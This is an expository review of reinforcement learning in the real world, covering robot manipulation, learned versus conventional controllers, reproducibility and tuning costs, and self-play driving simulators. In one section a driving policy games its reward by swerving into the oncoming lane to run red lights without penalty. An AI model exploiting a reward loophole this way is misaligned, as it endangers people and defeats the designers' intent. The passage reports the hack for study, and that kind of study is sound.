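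In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) put computing at roughly 200 hours on one data-centre graphics processor per round. This was modest compared with the human work. People gave the demonstrations, reset the scene, stood ready to correct the robot during hundreds of supervised attempts, and judged every result against several quality criteria. Their corrections could not replace the robot's own attempts. On T-shirts and shorts, a policy trained without the autonomous attempts did worse than one trained on all the data.

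### RL-100: practice without a giant model

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a separate, small policy for each of eight tasks, including pouring, bowling, folding towels, unscrewing a nut and loading an orange juicer. Each policy first imitated demonstrations, then improved through repeated offline reinforcement learning on its own stored attempts, followed by a short period of online learning.

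Average success rose from 68% after imitation to 92% after the offline stage and 100% after the online stage. Lei and colleagues put most of the practice into the offline stage because online learning needs the most resets, tuning and supervision. Both stages update the policy with PPO's clipped objective. PPO is a model-free method, although Lei and colleagues call the offline stage "model-guided" and use off-policy evaluation to decide which updates to accept.

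Across all tasks, people spent 12.5 hours giving 804 demonstrations, and the robots practised for about 85 hours. On most tasks, a supervisor pressed a key to mark each success. The trained policies were also fast. The robot pushed a T-shaped block into place 20 times in the time an expert operator took to do it 17 times by remote control.

The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials, and the juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. When conditions changed, the policies' success rate without retraining fell to an average of 90% across six variations, including 80% for towels of a new shape. Pouring into a new container succeeded only 60% of the time, even after one to three hours of extra training.

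### RL tokens: fifteen minutes of practice in a two-hour session

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a way to train a robot on only the hardest few seconds of a task. The large pretrained model stays frozen. An added component compresses the model's internal activity into a short summary, the RL token, from which two small networks learn. One estimates returns, and the other adjusts the movements the large model proposes. Because these networks are small, they can update hundreds of times a second on the robot. The method is again model-free, and a penalty keeps the adjusted movements close to those the large model learned from demonstrations.

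The company tested it on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The most precise stages became up to three times faster. On the Ethernet task, the median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 when a person steered the robot and 228 for the original model. Learning this took 15 minutes of robot data, but resets and other overhead stretched the session to two hours, so even an algorithm that needed no data would have shortened it by only an eighth.

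### What companies report about factory work

In November 2025 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced that it had used reinforcement learning on a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) reports the company's claims that its robots learn new skills in tens of minutes and complete 100% of their tasks over extended operation. AgiBot did not give the number of trials, so the 100% figure cannot be used to put a bound on the failure rate.

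The robot company Humanoid gives more detail about its own system in Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*. It trained two-armed robots on three industrial and service tasks, for three to five days of robot time each:

- In feeding bearing rings to a machine, throughput rose from 291 to 412 rings an hour.
- In picking bottles from a cluttered container and handing them to a person, success rose from 80% to 98%.
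- In lifting storage totes with both arms, success rose from 77.6% to 98.9%, and throughput from 122 to 279 totes an hour.

Practice on bottles also raised the robot's throughput by 40% on snack cans and 13% on small bags, neither of which it had handled during reinforcement learning. For all three tasks, the company started with a policy that imitated demonstrations and then improved it with PPO.

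Amin and colleagues had difficulty using a variant of PPO to improve on the policy learned from demonstrations, but their test differed from Humanoid's. Both companies' networks build a movement by refining random noise in several steps, which leaves no convenient formula for the action probabilities that PPO compares. Humanoid adds extra noise at one of the steps so that these probabilities can be computed. Its robots also kept sending in new attempts, as PPO normally requires, whereas Amin and colleagues applied PPO to stored ones. Their result is therefore evidence against PPO on old data, but only weak evidence about PPO with a steady supply of new data.

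Humanoid also had to keep its robots from damaging themselves as they explored. The arms yield on contact, and if the force at the wrist passes a threshold, the robot stops and reverses its recent movements. This ends the attempt, so the policy gradually learns to avoid such contacts. Unlike a safety filter, the cut-off acts only after the force has built up.

Humanoid is aiming for 99.9% success and argues that more robot time will be enough to reach it. It points out that the learning curve on a real robot has so far followed the curve from simulation, which eventually reaches 100%. But the company is extrapolating over the hardest part of the curve, because the last failures are likely to come from rare events, such as a damaged tote or an odd reflection, which a simulator is most likely to leave out. Humanoid describes learning at customers' sites as a plan, so its figures come from practice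 before deployment.

### From success rates to failures per hour

Even with a success rate of 98%, a robot that performs 100 tasks an hour fails twice an hour, or 16 times in an eight-hour shift. Humanoid's tote-lifting robot completes 279 lifts an hour with a success rate of 98.9%, which implies about three failures an hour. Before reinforcement learning, it failed about 35 times an hour. At the same pace, a success rate of 99.9% would mean one failure about every three and a half hours.

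How serious a failure is depends on what happens next. In the ring-feeding task, the final policy picked up rings in only 67% of attempts, but the robot tried again when it failed, and the company saw no case in its tests where a person had to step in. In the handover task, the robot sometimes reported a pick that it had not made. If nobody notices, the error passes into the next stage of the work. A single success rate combines these two kinds of failure, so a plant manager would need to know the rate of each.

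RL-100 had no failures in 1,000 trials, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.3%. That limit applies only to the average across the 15 combinations of task and policy version tested. Thirteen of the combinations had 50 trials each, so each could still have a failure rate of up to 6%, or six failures an hour at 100 tasks an hour. Towel folding, the most tested combination, had 250 trials without a failure, which limits its failure rate to 1.2%. Similarly, seven hours of juicing without a failure is compatible with an average of up to three failures every seven hours, and that limit holds only for the conditions in that mall.

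Showing that a robot fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A robot that lifts 280 totes an hour can complete them in 11 hours, but one that takes ten minutes to assemble a box would need 500 hours. For slow tasks, testing could therefore take longer than practice.

### Whether the cost has fallen or moved

Google's grasping policy needed half a million attempts. RECAP used fewer than 2,000 for each task in the table, although these tasks are much harder. The 1,920 box attempts took at most 320 robot-hours, since each could last no more than ten minutes.

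Much of that saving depends on work done beforehand. "Tens of thousands" of hours of demonstrations means at least 20,000, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, not counting resets or failed recordings. The pretrained model can serve many tasks, and across a hundred of them 20,000 hours comes to 200 hours each. A company that wants only one task would find the full 20,000 hours prohibitive unless somebody else had already collected the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues did not try RECAP on a network without pretraining, so their results cannot separate the contribution of RECAP from that of pretraining.

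RL-100 is the best evidence that practice now takes less time. Its small policies were not pretrained on robot data, and all eight tasks together took under 100 hours of demonstrations and practice, but each policy does only one job. Demonstrations were still essential, because a robot moving at random would almost never finish a box.

Neither approach has removed the cost of adapting to each new site. Amin and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for every task and tested each one in the setting where it had practised. Lei and colleagues say resets and recovery from failure are still bottlenecks. The number of attempts has fallen much faster than the human effort per attempt, so human effort now makes up a larger share of the total cost.

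### Learning from a fleet

Companies hope to train robots further on data from those already at work. Google's seven arms were an early version of this, because their attempts all trained one shared policy. The company Humanoid plans to continue training after it delivers its robots. Each robot would send data from its attempts to a central server and receive updated weights. Whenever a supervisor had to rescue a robot, the system would count that as a failure. Physical Intelligence also expects that deployed robots could become a major source of training data.

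A fleet would make practice cheaper, because the robots would be doing paid work and the supervisors would be there anyway. The reward signal would be less complete, however, because a fault that no supervisor noticed would count as a success. Progress would also be hard to measure. In one of Humanoid's training runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but it rose just as much for the original, frozen policy, which the company was still running in about a tenth of the episodes. The increase came from easier conditions around the robot rather than from the training.

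Continual learning also makes it harder to build a safety record. Thirty robots that each perform 100 tasks an hour complete 3,000 trials in an hour, enough to bound the failure rate at 0.1% if none fails. But every update from the server restarts the count. A fleet operator could test each version on a few robots before sending it to the rest, though learning would then be slower.

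## Repeating, tuning and comparing: learned controllers against conventional ones

Most factories, ships and aircraft already run on automatic controllers that engineers design from knowledge of the machine rather than train. Anyone proposing a learned controller has to justify its development cost against these. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compares four learning algorithms with one conventional method on four systems: a simulated chemical reactor, two simulated masses joined by a spring, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real 27-gram quadrotor drone.

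The conventional method was linear quadratic integral control (LQI). It starts from linear equations for the system and solves one matrix equation to find the controller that minimizes the sum of squared errors and squared control effort. That controller multiplies each measurement and the accumulated error by its own fixed number, then adds the results.

Three of the four learning algorithms, PPO, DDPG and TD3, were model-free. DDPG trains a policy network to choose the action that a value network rates highest. TD3 is a more cautious version of DDPG that trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. The fourth, TD-MPC2, learns a model of the system and plans with it. The reward for all four was the LQI cost with its sign reversed.

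Each controller had to bring its system to a target value and hold it there. The settling time is how long the output takes to come within 2% of its final value and stay there. The tracking error is the squared distance from the target, added up over the run. The ranges cover the four learning algorithms.

| System | Settling time, LQI | Settling time, learned | Tracking error, LQI | Tracking error, learned |
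|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 7.7 s | 3.3–8.1 s | 2.0 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Two masses and a spring | 5.7 s | 7.7–10.7 s | 6.0 | 7.1–8.6 |
| Underwater vehicle | 6.6 s | 2.8–4.5 s | 15.2 | 1.7–7.4 |
| Real drone, height only | 3.6 s | 3.0–4.3 s | 1.6 | 1.8–2.3 |

LQI performed better than the learned controllers on the spring system, although it used two to three times as much control effort. All four learned controllers beat it on the underwater vehicle, where drag grows with the square of speed and linear equations fit badly. In the drone simulation, every learned controller settled sooner than LQI, but on the real drone only DDPG and TD3 did, and LQI had the smallest tracking error.

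The reactor result is weaker evidence for learning than it looks. The reactor's equations are linear, so LQI already comes close to minimizing the cost function. A policy that settles faster mainly balances speed and effort differently. An engineer could also get a faster response from LQI by changing the weights in the cost function, but Agyei and colleagues deliberately used the same weights for every system.

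The learned controllers also had much less margin for error. On the spring system, LQI had a gain margin of 21 decibels, meaning the motor could respond about 11 times as strongly as the designer assumed before the system became unstable. The learned controllers had margins of 1.4 to 2.9 decibels, so a response about 18% to 39% stronger than assumed was enough to reach that point. Their figures are approximate because the measure comes from the theory of linear controllers, and these controllers are neural networks. Agyei and colleagues conclude that on standard tasks of this kind, learned controllers do not perform significantly better than simple conventional ones.

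### Why one good training run proves little

The LQI calculation gives the same controller every time, while a learning algorithm gives a different policy for each random seed. Agyei and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds and based their main results on the policy with the highest return. They also published averages for the underwater vehicle. The selected TD3 policy settled in 2.8 seconds and overshot the target by 8.6%, compared with averages of 3.5 seconds and 11.1% over the five seeds. The selected policy was not better on every measure for every algorithm, since PPO's overshot more than the average across its seeds.

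In 2018 Henderson and colleagues found that training standard algorithms with identical settings but different random seeds could produce learning curves that did not overlap. They also found that separate implementations of the same algorithm could perform very differently. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues showed that a handful of runs can easily give a misleading ranking. If a change to an algorithm has no effect, the changed version will still get the higher average about half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues took this uncertainty into account.

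Newer work still finds large differences between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another model-free algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated tasks. SAC varied less than PPO. On a task of swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, a team that trains three policies has a 34% chance of seeing no failure, and one that trains five has a 17% chance.

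The usual statistics can hide such failures. A confidence interval for the average score narrows with more runs, however much the policies differ. On the pendulum, the range within one standard deviation of the average also missed the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood instead measure the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of scores. In their tests of supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, this gap was never above 5%. Adding normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady scale, narrowed the gap for PPO but made little difference to SAC.

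A company deploys only one policy, so it can discard failed training runs if testing catches them. If 30% of runs fail and testing catches every failure, each usable policy takes about 1.4 runs on average, a small overhead in a simulator. Discarding runs helps less when the differences between policies are subtle. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes an agent for early drug trials that picked the correct dose between 53.8% and 58.1% of the time, depending on the seed, a spread too wide to show which learning rate was better. Picking the policy with the highest test score also overstates its performance, as happens when traders choose the best of many backtests. Other teams may then be unable to match a published result, and one attempt to repeat the scores of the driving agent Gigaflow failed.

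### What tuning costs

Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the discount factor. With five seeds each, it needs 100 training runs before the run that produces the policy it deploys. On the underwater vehicle, a PPO run took about four minutes, so 100 runs would take about seven hours. A TD-MPC2 run took 57 minutes, so 100 would take about four days. The robots in the RL-100 project practised for about 11 hours per task, so 100 such runs would occupy one robot for about 46 days without a break.

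If the team then changes the reward, the best settings may change too, so the team has to repeat the tuning runs. Three versions of the reward take 300 runs. Doing these runs on real hardware would also be dangerous. While learning to steer the simulated underwater vehicle, the controllers lost stability in about 106 episodes with DDPG, 1,100 with PPO and nearly 4,000 with TD-MPC2.

The team could cut the search to 36 runs by trying each combination with one seed, then running only the best four with another four seeds each. But if the best combination fails 30% of the time, as PPO did on the pendulum, the first pass has a 30% chance of discarding it.

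Good default settings would save more. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with 200 runs per dataset for most algorithms. This took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per policy. The paper covers offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning, so it provides little evidence about tuning agents that gather their own experience.

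Tuning changed which algorithms looked best. On 49 datasets, implicit Q-learning did worse than an older algorithm when both used published settings, but better once Omi and colleagues had tuned them. Tuning also made plain imitation, which often came near the bottom in an earlier comparison, much more competitive. No algorithm was best on every dataset. From the same runs, they derived default settings that carry over to other datasets and reduce the tuning a new task needs. However, they could compare policies by running each one in its simulator, while a hospital with only patient records would have to rely on off-policy evaluation.

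### Nine conditions that benchmarks leave out

Even a well-tuned agent may have trained under conditions that are too easy. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine difficulties of real systems:

- The agent has to learn from few trials on the real system.
- Sensors, motors or rewards respond late.
- The agent has to handle many measurements and possible actions.
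- Some limits allow no violations, or very few.
- Sensors miss part of the state, or the system changes over time.
- The reward combines several goals or specifies them poorly.
- The agent has to choose each action as fast as the system requires.
- Training has to rely on past records.
- Operators want to know why the agent acts as it does.

They also argued that a test should include the worst case, such as the user the system serves worst, because an average can hide it.

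In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added most of these difficulties to four simulated tasks and trained two leading model-free algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with five seeds each. Delayed observations and actions quickly lowered the scores. Delayed rewards did much less harm, except on the humanoid, and scores on the other tasks dropped significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. Adding measurements that contained only noise hardly affected the scores. To test changing dynamics, they trained policies under normal conditions and then altered properties such as friction or leg length. In many cases the policy failed completely.

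They then combined the difficulties. At the "easy" level, observations and actions arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Observations and actions were also slightly noisy, sensors had a 1% chance of a one-step fault, and on most tasks the dynamics varied a little between episodes. Each of these difficulties alone had left performance close to its best. The table gives D4PG's average scores, out of a maximum of 1,000.

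| Difficulty | Swinging up a pole on a cart | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did even worse on the humanoid, falling from 788 to 1 at the easy level. The four-legged walker held up best, probably because it is the most stable of the four bodies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used both algorithms without any remedy for these conditions. The walking robots and the Rubik's cube hand coped with delay and noise partly because their engineers had added domain randomisation and, for the hand, a memory. The scores therefore measure how much performance standard algorithms lose without such remedies. They also show that passing a separate test for each difficulty is weak evidence that an agent can handle all of them at once.

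### Assumptions that fail in use: 66 cybersecurity papers

Cybersecurity is difficult for learned agents because attackers change their methods and defenders see only part of what happens. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 and checked each for 11 methodological faults. Two reviewers read every paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Every paper had at least two of the faults, wholly or in part, and the average was 5.8.

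Many of the papers left out details a reader would need to judge or repeat the training. Only 21 fully reported their hyperparameters, 44 did not properly analyse how results varied between runs, and 47 gave incomplete or no evidence that training had settled on a stable policy.

The least common fault was relying on assumptions that real use could not satisfy, such as perfect knowledge of a network's state or unlimited queries to the system under attack. It affected 19 papers, ten of them fully. Related faults were more common. The test environment was at least partly too simple in 27 papers, and 36 did not fully deal with attackers or systems that change over time.

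McFadden and colleagues showed how much such assumptions can lower performance by training agents to defend a simulated network of 13 machines. The best possible score was 0, and damage made the score negative. An agent that had always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 when tested in the same order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first dropped much less when the order was reversed, from −15.8 to −21.0.

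Changing the attacker's strategy also lowered the agents' scores. One simulated attacker went straight for the critical server, while another tried to take over the whole network on the way. Agents trained only against the direct attacker scored −104.1 against the other one, compared with −61.0 for agents that had trained against it. Agents trained against both scored −79.2, but their score against the direct attacker fell from −19.0 to −40.2. Like domain randomisation, the more varied training made the agents less fragile but somewhat worse in the familiar case.

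### When a learned controller does win

The underwater vehicle is the clearest success in the comparison by Agyei and colleagues, and the result does not depend on a favorable random seed. TD3's settling time averaged 3.5 seconds across seeds, little more than half of LQI's 6.6. However, the selected TD3 policy's rudder signal changed more than six times as much over the run as LQI's.

The learned controllers' lead grew in a harder test. Agyei and colleagues asked for a larger turn, limited how far and how fast the rudder could move, and added noise, a disturbance and dynamics that the controllers' designs had not included. LQI's oscillations kept growing. All four learned controllers stayed stable even though they had not been trained for these conditions, but they overshot by 20% to 58% and took 18 to 25 seconds to settle. LQI failed partly because it kept accumulating error while the rudder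 was at its limit. The comparison left out the standard remedies for this problem, and Agyei and colleagues do not claim that learning beats conventional methods designed for such conditions.

The choice of baseline matters in other comparisons too. In *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), PPO beat simple rules at releasing water from a simulated dam over 13 one-year test episodes. The rule that used the most information only followed a moving average of past demand. PPO also earned more than simple rules did from a battery on a small power grid, but its profits varied widely.

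Model predictive control is harder for learned controllers to beat. At each step it uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, then carries out only the first action. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) reports a test in which TD3, after hyperparameter tuning and a million training steps, did worse than a predictive controller with no training. A 2023 talk at an AIChE chemical engineering conference, *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, judged that learned controllers were unlikely to replace predictive control in process plants.

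Ideally, a team would know before training whether learning could improve on a conventional controller. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) proposes a screening test that identifies control problems where a model-based controller should suffice. The researchers checked the test's predictions on three problems, tuning both the predictive controller and the learning agents and running five seeds. If such a test proves reliable on real plants, a team could avoid the hundred training runs wherever the conventional controller is already good enough.

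## Driving learned by self-play: Gigaflow and the attempt to repeat it for Tartu

Engineers can write down the equations that a reactor or an underwater vehicle follows. A car also has to deal with other drivers, who react to what it does, so a driving simulator needs simulated drivers. Engineers can write rules for them or replay recorded traffic, but rule-based drivers are predictable and recorded ones do not react. Self-play avoids both problems by having copies of the policy in training drive every car, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Self-play had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess.

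*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to driving on a far larger scale than any earlier work. Apple's system, Gigaflow, used no recordings of human drivers.

### How Gigaflow trains a driver

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The worlds use eight synthetic town maps, which the system stretches and mirrors into 128 variants. Every road user has a random destination, and one network controls them all, from pedestrians to lorries. The network receives a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, along with the road layout and traffic lights. It receives no camera images and no information about where other road users are going.

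The reward has nine terms. Drivers earn points for reaching waypoints and lose them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing and harsh acceleration, among other things. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random weights for most of these terms, separately for each driver, and gives them to the policy as an input. A driver loses between 1 and 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, depending on the weight, and earns 1 for a waypoint. A driver with the lowest weight therefore loses no more in such a crash than it gains at a single waypoint, so it drives recklessly. Because drivers cannot see each other's weights, a careful driver has to be ready for a reckless one. An engineer can make the trained policy cautious by setting its reward weights, without retraining it.

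To make the traffic even less predictable, the simulator sometimes stops up to 5% of drivers from seeing other vehicles, and it makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

Discounting caused a problem at red lights because waiting could reduce a driver's expected reward by more than the penalty for running the light. Gigaflow uses γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so a 60-second wait reduces the value of everything that follows by about 18%. A driver that expects 10 points from the rest of its trip would lose 1.8 points by waiting, while the penalty for running the light is at most 1 point. The team therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds during training, which reduces the loss from waiting to about 0.3 points. The trained policy also waited at longer lights in tests.

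Training uses PPO with one addition, advantage filtering. Most driving is uneventful, and the value function soon predicts its outcome almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from it. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest recent advantages. This removes about 80% of the data and makes training 2.3 times as fast. In a shorter test, a policy trained without the filter also levelled off at a lower score.

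The policy and value networks have six million parameters combined, which is small by current standards. They trained on 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At less than $5 per million km, the full run cost at most about $8,000. That figure excludes earlier development, in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained many policies, watched videos of their crashes and found that rare simulator bugs caused many of them. The simulator had counted some cars as off the road when they crossed gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes.

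### Benchmark scores and 3 million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks, with no further training. CARLA sets routes of one to three kilometres through simulated towns, with hazards such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes a few seconds long, recorded by real cars, and replace the surrounding traffic with rule-based cars.

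The policy beat the best earlier system on all three benchmarks. It scored 93 out of 100 on the CARLA Leaderboard routes, compared with 90 for a hand-built driver, and 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2. On Waymax it collided in 0.43% of scenes, while the best earlier policy in the comparison, which imitated human drivers, collided in 4.59%. The team reviewed all 187 Waymax collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a rule-based car swerved into it or the scene began with two road users overlapping. This was the team's own judgement, although it published videos of the failures.

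In a longer test, the policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. But the policy drove under much easier conditions than people do. Every other driver was a copy of the policy with its weights set for caution. The team had also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and made each car appear slightly larger to its own driver, which added clearance. The result shows that Gigaflow produces very stable simulated traffic, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among people.

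### The Tartu attempt

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming eventually to drive a real car there. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and replaced the synthetic towns with a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They kept the randomised reward weights and PPO.

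They also had to make the physics more realistic, because in early versions cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds. They limited tyre grip and varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% without telling the policy. Without this domain randomisation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond in more complicated ways.

The team trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each. One, called Deep Sets, summarises each type of object separately and has a memory. The other, a Transformer, relates every object to every other but uses only the current observation. The table gives their driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes. The score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

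| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance and Deep Sets 56%, but the Transformer lost its lead because of violations. On Waymax, the gap to Gigaflow was smaller, and the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes.

These scores are weak evidence that Gigaflow's results cannot be repeated. Each Tartu network trained for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor and was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and Deep Sets on 630, against 9,500 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow had also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies had not trained on those towns before the test. Sisask and colleagues were more interested in whether the approach could work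 in Tartu than in matching Gigaflow's scores, and their most useful results come from examining individual failures.

In 45% of the CARLA scenarios, the car left its route, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17% it got stuck. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and waited indefinitely for each other to move.

The team also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had no need to give way to anyone and drove on. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The violations probably happened because the map uses the same line for "stop" and "give way". Most such lines in Tartu mean "give way", so the team added no penalty for crossing one without stopping.

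### The red-light reward hack

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car that touches the line while it is red loses up to 1 point. The line does not continue across the oncoming lane, so the Transformer learned to move into that lane just before the junction, pass the end of the line and drive through on red without a penalty.

The other reward terms only weakly discourage driving in the oncoming lane. At the highest weight used in training, a driver going directly against the lane's direction loses about 0.25 points per second, the same amount that one waypoint earns. The penalty for crossing the red line is four times as large. Half the drivers in training had alignment weights of at most a tenth of the maximum, so they lost no more than 0.025 points per second. Waiting also reduces the value of every later reward by delaying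 it. A short spell in the oncoming lane can therefore earn the most reward of the three choices, even though it is the most dangerous.

This trick accounts for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. In the other 84%, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. The Tartu simulator allows this, but CARLA counts it as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction.

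The team would have struggled to find the hack in its own simulator's statistics, because that simulator counts no violation when a car drives around the line. The hack showed up in CARLA because CARLA checks red lights differently. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would remove the loophole. They note that Gigaflow appears to have modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its cars ran very few red lights. They can't explain the difference.

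### Stop lines and crosswalks

To see which traffic rules the Transformer had learned, the team built test scenes on the Tartu map. Cars that had to change lanes before turning did so correctly in 127 of 128 scenes, although before left turns they usually changed lanes only in the last one to three seconds.

In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would make them collide if neither slowed down. One was on the main road and the other faced a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. The team then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the scenes again. The outcome changed in only one scene. The policy seems to ignore the lines and decide which car goes first from their positions and speeds.

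That works as long as both cars run the same policy. A human driver on the side road would expect the car on the main road to keep going, and a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to stop.

When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, drove over it in front of the person in 15%, and passed behind them in the other 71%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85%, but in most of those cases the car drove over an occupied crosswalk.

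They conclude that the policies are not ready for real traffic because they crash and leave the road too often, and follow traffic rules inconsistently. They also trained the policies on perfect information about every other road user, which no real car has.

### What separates both results from a road

Perfect perception is the most obvious of these assumptions. In both simulators, the policy receives the position and speed of nearby vehicles directly. A real car has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors, which miss some objects, misplace others and cannot see behind a parked van. Gigaflow added some noise and hid part of the scene, and its policy handled the imperfect object data in nuPlan and Waymax. But no test combined the policy with a working perception system, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say sensing would need much closer modelling before anyone could use the policy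 in a vehicle.

Both systems also rely on other drivers to help avoid crashes. In the Tartu data, drivers who cared least about collisions, with a weight below 0.1, made up a tenth of the simulated population, so just under a fifth of random pairs would include one. Yet they took part in 49% of the collisions. The other driver's level of care made little difference, which suggests that one careful driver has limited ability to prevent a crash. Gigaflow trained among the same mixture of careful and reckless drivers, but its figure of 3 million km comes from traffic in which everyone was careful.

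The reward terms take the place of traffic law but omit much of it. A designer can penalize touching a red line with a few lines of code, but yielding is much harder to define. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line, because the answer depends on what the other car would otherwise have done. Without such a measure they cannot reward yielding, so they propose learning it from human drivers.

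### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving data such a policy needs. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It didn't penalize driving on the wrong side or in reverse, so the policy had to learn these conventions from human data.

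They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate human drivers from recordings by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Then they froze it and trained a separate policy by self-play, minimising

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · average of KL( anchor ‖ policy )

L_PPO is the usual PPO objective, written as a loss. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Suppose the anchor waits at a narrow gap with probability 0.9. A policy that waits with probability 0.8 has a KL of about 0.04, and one that waits with probability 0.1 has a KL of about 1.8. The policy can still depart from the anchor where the reward justifies it, and in the tests it drove much better than the anchor.

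Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. The table shows the results on 10,000 new scenes, each up to nine seconds long, in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. Success means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
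| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of data had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The anchored policy's remaining collisions were also milder. Of these, 2% changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises steeply, compared with 23% of the unanchored policy's collisions. This is partly because the anchored policy drives more slowly, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38.

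Cars with an anchor collided less but left the road about twice as often, so the success rate with 30 minutes of data was almost the same as with none. A collision rate of 0.7% means one at-fault collision for every 21 minutes of driving at most, though some of those collisions may have been unavoidable because recorded cars can't brake or swerve. On the 200 hardest scenes, the collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of these results would carry over to a real road.

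*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the simulation company Applied Intuition and at Berkeley, had used a larger anchor, a model trained on a large collection of human driving. It also rewarded the policy for each action to which the model assigned a high probability. The researchers had found self-play with ordinary rewards produced cars that accelerated unnaturally towards their goals and swerved sharply to avoid collisions. Their policy scored 0.741 on a Waymo measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the best imitation model they tested. It ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which makes it useful as simulated traffic for testing other driving software.

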